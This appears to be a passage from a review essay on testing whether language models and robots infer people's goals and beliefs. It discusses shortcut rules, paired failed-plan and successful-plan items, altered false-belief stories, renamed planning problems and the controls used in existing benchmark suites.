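In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each saw a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, but not the other's picture. Unlike in the reward-learning tests, the robot had a list of possible goals, which were four candidates for the person's picture. For each candidate, the language model GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do and compared the prediction with what the person had done.

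Five people worked with three versions of the robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 with a version that did not estimate the person's picture. The third version, which used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 10.2 steps. That average mostly reflects abandoned attempts, because only one person completed the task and the other four gave up in frustration.

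Two copies of the reinforcement-learning system succeeded together in all ten simulated trials, taking five steps on average. Two language-model planners succeeded in 60% of trials, and mixed pairs never succeeded. The reinforcement-learning policies had trained with each other, so they may have learned behaviour that only another such policy could follow. A perfect success rate with one partner is therefore poor evidence that a robot can infer a different partner's goals.

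Success with people can also be a misleading measure of inference. Everyone finished the task with the robot that did not estimate their picture. They could talk to it and suggest where to put a piece, so the team could succeed without the robot inferring much from their actions. A robot might also infer the picture correctly and still fail because it plans badly.

The robot's stated probabilities measure its inference more directly. The probability it gave the correct picture started at 25% and rose, on average, after each of two updates. But these updates could also draw on conversation, and five people are too few to show how reliable the inference was. To test the inference on flawed behaviour, Mangalindan and colleagues could record the probabilities just before a person misplaces a piece and again just after, before the person corrects or mentions the mistake.

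## Checking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface cue, such as the direction the agent is facing, that lets a system answer correctly without reasoning about the agent's plan. To tell whether a system is using a shortcut or reasoning, the tester needs questions where the two lead to different answers.

### Rules that could earn a good score

| Rule | Why it can score well | Control that breaks it |
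|---|---|---|
| Name the outcome the agent reached, or one it can still reach | Most demonstrations succeed | Failures in which the outcome and the goal differ |
| Name the object nearest the agent, or the last one it touched | People walk towards what they want | The same movements under different rules |
| Name the goal that shares most words with the actions | Someone building a tower handles the blocks in it | New names for the objects and actions |
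| Name the most usual goal | Some goals are more common than others | The same question with the actions removed |
| Name the first option | The designer may not have shuffled the list | The same options in a different order |

The closed restaurant separates outcome from goal, and the reusable key changes the rules while the movements stay the same.

An observer can legitimately beat chance without seeing the actions, because some goals are more common than others and Bayes' rule starts from a prior. The useful measure is how much the observer's score improves when it sees the actions.

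A tester can catch any rule that ignores the actions by revealing them a few at a time, but has to look at more than accuracy. On the planning problems, GPT-4o narrowed its answers to fewer goals as it saw more actions, even though its accuracy stayed flat.

No tester will think of every rule, so Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, had a language model read a sample of questions and answers from a suite and propose rules, such as "choose the last container mentioned". The researchers turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the suite. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well features such as an option's length predicted the right answer.

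Four of the eight test suites checked had shortcuts. In Hi-ToM, which asks what one character thinks another thinks, a single rule about where the object was when a certain character left scored 95%. Questions about intentions were less vulnerable to shortcuts than questions that only require tracking where things are.

MMToM-QA passed the audit, although the rule described earlier, which checks only whether the person is about to open the container, correctly answers all 300 belief questions. With guesses on the other 300 questions, that rule scores 75%, high enough that the suite should have failed. Adding the rule for the 75 goal questions whose wording reveals the answer raises the expected score to 81%. Zhong and colleagues then trained a small model on part of the suite, raising the model's score from 45.0% to 83.3%. The model may have learned to reason about people, but the two rules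 with guessing would score almost as high.

### A failed plan and its successful twin

Suppose an agent starts beside a yellow key. A corridor leads to a yellow door, which opens into a small room. A second yellow door, on the far side of that room, leads to a red gem. Two other gems lie in the open, a yellow one next to the first door and a blue one near the start. A third yellow door, near the start, leads to a side room with two more keys. The agent takes the key, walks past the yellow gem and opens the first door. The tester stops the record there and asks which gem the agent wants.

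The tester writes two versions that differ in only one sentence of the rules. In the failed version, each key works only once. The agent should have opened the side room first, and now it will get stuck at the second door. In the successful version, a key works any number of times, so the agent will go on to collect the red gem. The right answer is the red gem in both versions.

An observer could still pass by naming the gem straight ahead. The tester therefore adds a third version in which the yellow gem is the goal, keys work only once, and the yellow gem lies in a corner of the room between the two doors. The agent makes the same moves as before, but opening the first door is now a good plan for reaching the yellow gem and a mistake for reaching the red one.

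To see what an inverse planner would answer, take the invented probabilities from the earlier example with one key and two gems. A short-sighted agent that wants the red gem has a 0.40 chance of wasting its key on the first door, and an agent with no reason to open the door has a 0.05 chance of doing so. Suppose also that an agent opens the door 90% of the time when that is the best plan. If all three gems are equally likely beforehand, the posterior for red in the failed version is

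0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80

In the twin it is 0.90 / 1.00, or 0.90. In the third version, the posterior for yellow is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.05), or 0.67. For a Boltzmann observer, the 0.40 becomes 0.02.

| Observer or rule | Failed plan | Successful twin | Yellow gem moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Red | Red | Yellow |
| A gem the agent can still reach | Yellow or blue | Any | Yellow or blue |
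| Nearest gem | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Gem that shares a word with the key and door | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Gem straight ahead | Red | Red | Red |
| Most usual goal (say, blue) | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| First option (say, red) | Red | Red | Red |
| Boltzmann observer | Yellow or blue, 42% each | Red, 90% | Yellow, 93% |
| Planner that allows for short-sightedness | Red, 80% | Red, 90% | Yellow, 67% |

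Only the last observer gets all three right. The tester should count how many whole sets of three a model gets right, because guessing at random gets a whole set right only once in 27 tries. Painting the key and doors green would also distinguish a model that picks the nearest gem from one that picks the gem sharing a word with them, since both would pick yellow here.

An observer can still pass all three with a cleverer rule, which is to name the nearest gem behind the door the agent opened. The tester can catch this by keeping the third map but making keys reusable. Opening the door is then a good plan for either gem, so the planner assigns a probability of 49% each to red and yellow, while an observer using the rule stays confident of yellow. No fixed set of controls excludes every possible rule, but with each new item, the rules that still pass have to be more like planning.

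When a study reports only separate averages for the original and altered items, a formula that Zhong and colleagues use gives a lower limit on how often a model gets both right:

minimum share = (original accuracy + altered accuracy − 1) / original accuracy

If a model solves 90% of the successful twins and 60% of the failed plans, it must have solved both plans in at least 50% of the pairs. It therefore solved at least 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%, of the failed plans whose twins it solved.

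### Small changes to familiar stories

The best-known use of altered items concerns beliefs. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 passed classic false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside it, and reads the label. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made one change at a time to these stories. Each change should have changed the correct answer, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the original one.

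de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, later wrote new stories on the same principles, since newer models might have seen Ullman's in training. The table sets their results beside the original ones. The last three columns average the scores on two items for each change.

| Change | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer | Claude without reasoning | Claude with reasoning | GPT-5 |
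|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is inside | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
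| Mark tells John he will move the cat | 97% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | – | – | – |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The argument is sound when the altered item requires only the ability being tested. Most of the replies dispute whether these items meet that condition.

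GPT-3.5's answers could also change for reasons that have little to do with minds. When the bag was transparent, it said Sam believed the bag held chocolate but favoured popcorn as the food she loves eating. An earlier version of the paper had reported chocolate for both, apparently because the prompt contained an accidental double space.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which models go wrong. They took 14 stories about transparent containers, added one phrase at a time, and asked GPT-4 about each version 20 times. It was right 20% of the time on the original stories. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. When the character instead recognised what the label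 said, GPT-4 scored only 27%, so the extra length can't explain the improvement.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but failed to infer that people recognise what they look at. Their result locates the problem well. But telling GPT-4 that the character recognises the contents nearly gives away her belief, so its 90% score on those stories is weak evidence of how well it infers beliefs for itself.

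The newer models' remaining failures are harder to explain. In one of the new stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is away. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues think models overlook the flower's visibility because they cannot picture the scene. Claude's words fit a simpler explanation, that it recognised the familiar story and gave the familiar answer. The study has only two items per change, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

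In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) accept part of the criticism. They cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still much better than the models. Altered stories are longer and may test knowledge of physics as well as minds. The wording can also mislead readers. If a story says Sam can't smell or taste what is in a plastic bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and give the bag's label more weight.

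The same problem would affect stories about failed attempts. In "Unfortunately, the key broke in the first door", the word "unfortunately" reveals that the agent still needed the key. A tester who wants the reader to infer the goal should leave that word out and use the same neutral style for the matching story in which the attempt succeeds.

### Changing the names

Renaming objects should not change the right answer. This check has been tried mainly in planning, where the model has to produce a plan instead of recognising one. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains, then replaced every name with a random string.

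| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | None |

Names clearly help these models, but the strongest, Gemini, does almost as well without them. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised domains, for instance identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from its structure. It could therefore have been remembering similar problems. But with the names disguised, it solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it did not, so recognising the domain doesn't seem to explain its success.

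A tester can also rename things gradually. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the predicates (the words for facts such as "on" and "clear") in a block-stacking domain. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the normal words to 40.0% once all of them had been replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow.

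Goal recognition still needs the same test. A drop in the score would need careful interpretation, because random strings are both less informative and harder to keep track of than ordinary words. Swapping ordinary words avoids this problem. If the tester calls the red gem "yellow" and the yellow gem "red" throughout, the text is as easy to read as before. An observer that matches words will change its answer, while a planner will still pick the same object.

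### One problem in two settings

A tester can also replace the whole story while keeping its logic. John Muchovej, Amanda Royka and colleagues did this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (February 2026) with the test described earlier, in which GPT-4o predicts whether Jason will open a box or a basket. The box is next to him, the basket is about 50 steps away, and each holds apples, oranges or both. They took GPT-4o's answer from the probabilities it gave to the words "box" and "basket".

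They compared these answers with a rule-based model of human judgment, which weighs beliefs, desires and effort, and with simpler models that leave some of these out. GPT-4o agreed most with the full model. But Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't, which is true in 36 of the 243 cases. Always answering "box" is therefore right 85% of the time. The full model matched GPT-4o's answers better than this rule did, so GPT-4o was doing more than always answering "box", but most of the cases could not show this.

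The second task has the same logic. A man at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he cannot see both. The choice is between action and romance films instead of apples and oranges, and he has to wait instead of walk. GPT-4o's answers again matched the full human model best, but less closely than in the first task. The next-best match was a model that ignores beliefs.

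The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer the man's beliefs, his desires or both from his choice. An observer who applies the same general understanding of people to both settings should give matching answers. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers correlated across the two settings.

| What GPT-4o was asked for | Correlation between the settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
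| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

The weakest result is for desires, which are the closest thing here to goals. GPT-4o reached almost unrelated conclusions about what the man liked in the two stories, even though they contained equivalent evidence.

These results call for caution, partly because the researchers did not give the tasks to people, who might also treat a wait of 85 minutes differently from a walk of 50 steps. The prompts printed in a shorter, earlier paper, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, also use "would" in the question about which container the man chooses but "should" in the question about which film. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a correlation of 0.18 for desires, but a repeat of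 the study should remove both.

The last test was the consistency check described earlier, which compares GPT-4o's inferences with the inferences its own predictions imply. In the fruit task, the two were not positively correlated. For the film task, the earlier paper reports correlations of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

Under the more lenient standard, GPT-4o only has to predict the man's action from its own inference. In the film task it did so for 83.5% of the desires, 81.1% of the beliefs and 88.9% of the joint inferences. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated.

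GPT-4o's inferences do have some connection with its predictions, though a looser one than a single model of behaviour would produce. The test pairs every situation with both possible actions, so an observer that ignored the action would pass only 50% of the time. A perfect score may also be impossible. Under the human model's rules, five of the nine combinations of beliefs give the man no reason to choose the later film, whatever he likes, so even an observer that followed that model perfectly would pass only 72% of the desire questions.

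The study covers one model, released in May 2024, and the method only works with models whose word probabilities are available. A tester could still use the method on failed plans by asking a model how likely an agent would be to waste its key if it wanted each gem, then checking whether the model's answer about the goal follows from those estimates.

### Objections to the controls

People take shortcuts too. The toddlers who completed an adult's failed acts may have relied on how the parts fitted together, and an adult who sees someone walking towards a gem doesn't usually count the keys. An easy cue that is nearly always right is worth using. The controls should therefore test whether observers keep following the cue when the rest of the evidence contradicts it. People should answer the same items, since Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

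A model can also fail a control because it misread the picture, lost track of the state or answered in the wrong format. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) offers a tool for checking this, PDDL-MIND, which gives the model a verified record of the state. Errors that disappear with this record came from misreading or losing track, so those that remain are better evidence of weak reasoning about beliefs. Before asking about the goal in the key-and-door item, the tester could supply the position of every object and ask how many doors one key can open.

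The most basic objection is that behaviour alone cannot prove how a system reached its answer. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from using the same computation to reach them. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. They also warn that a company can train a model on published trick questions until it passes them, without improving how it reasons. They therefore prefer models that researchers can inspect and that are no longer being updated.

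de Haan and colleagues take the opposite view and treat acting as if one had a skill as having it. For an assistant, that is mostly right. Someone who needs a door opened cares whether the assistant infers the goal reliably, including in unfamiliar cases, and a wide range of paired items can measure that. A claim that a model plans in reverse needs evidence from inside it as well. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) combines the two by examining how language models represent beliefs with stories designed to defeat copying, recency and familiar templates. Without such stories, a researcher could find the part of the network that carries out a shortcut and mistake it for the part that represents beliefs.

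### Controls in the existing suites

The table shows which controls the main suites include. A dash means that there seem to be no published results with that control. De Haan and colleagues describe the renamed version of MMToM-QA, which is text-only and replaces the names of objects and places with letters.

| Suite | Outcome differs from goal | Same movements, different rules or facts | New names or setting | Actions removed | Options reordered | Evidence added in stages |
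|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem and block puzzles with mistakes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Baby Intuitions Benchmark | – | Partly: objects swap places | – | – | – | – |
| AGENT | Partly: some agents give up | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gem puzzles with changed key rules | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Planning problems given to language models | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, with gaps |
| MMToM-QA | Partly: some searches fail | – | Yes | – | – | – |
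| MuMA-ToM | Partly: some searches fail | – | – | – | – | – |
| BigToM | Partly, but the story states the goal | Partly: the character sees a change or misses it | – | – | – | – |
| Restaurant routes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Fruit and film tasks | Partly: some beliefs are false | – | Yes | – | – | – |
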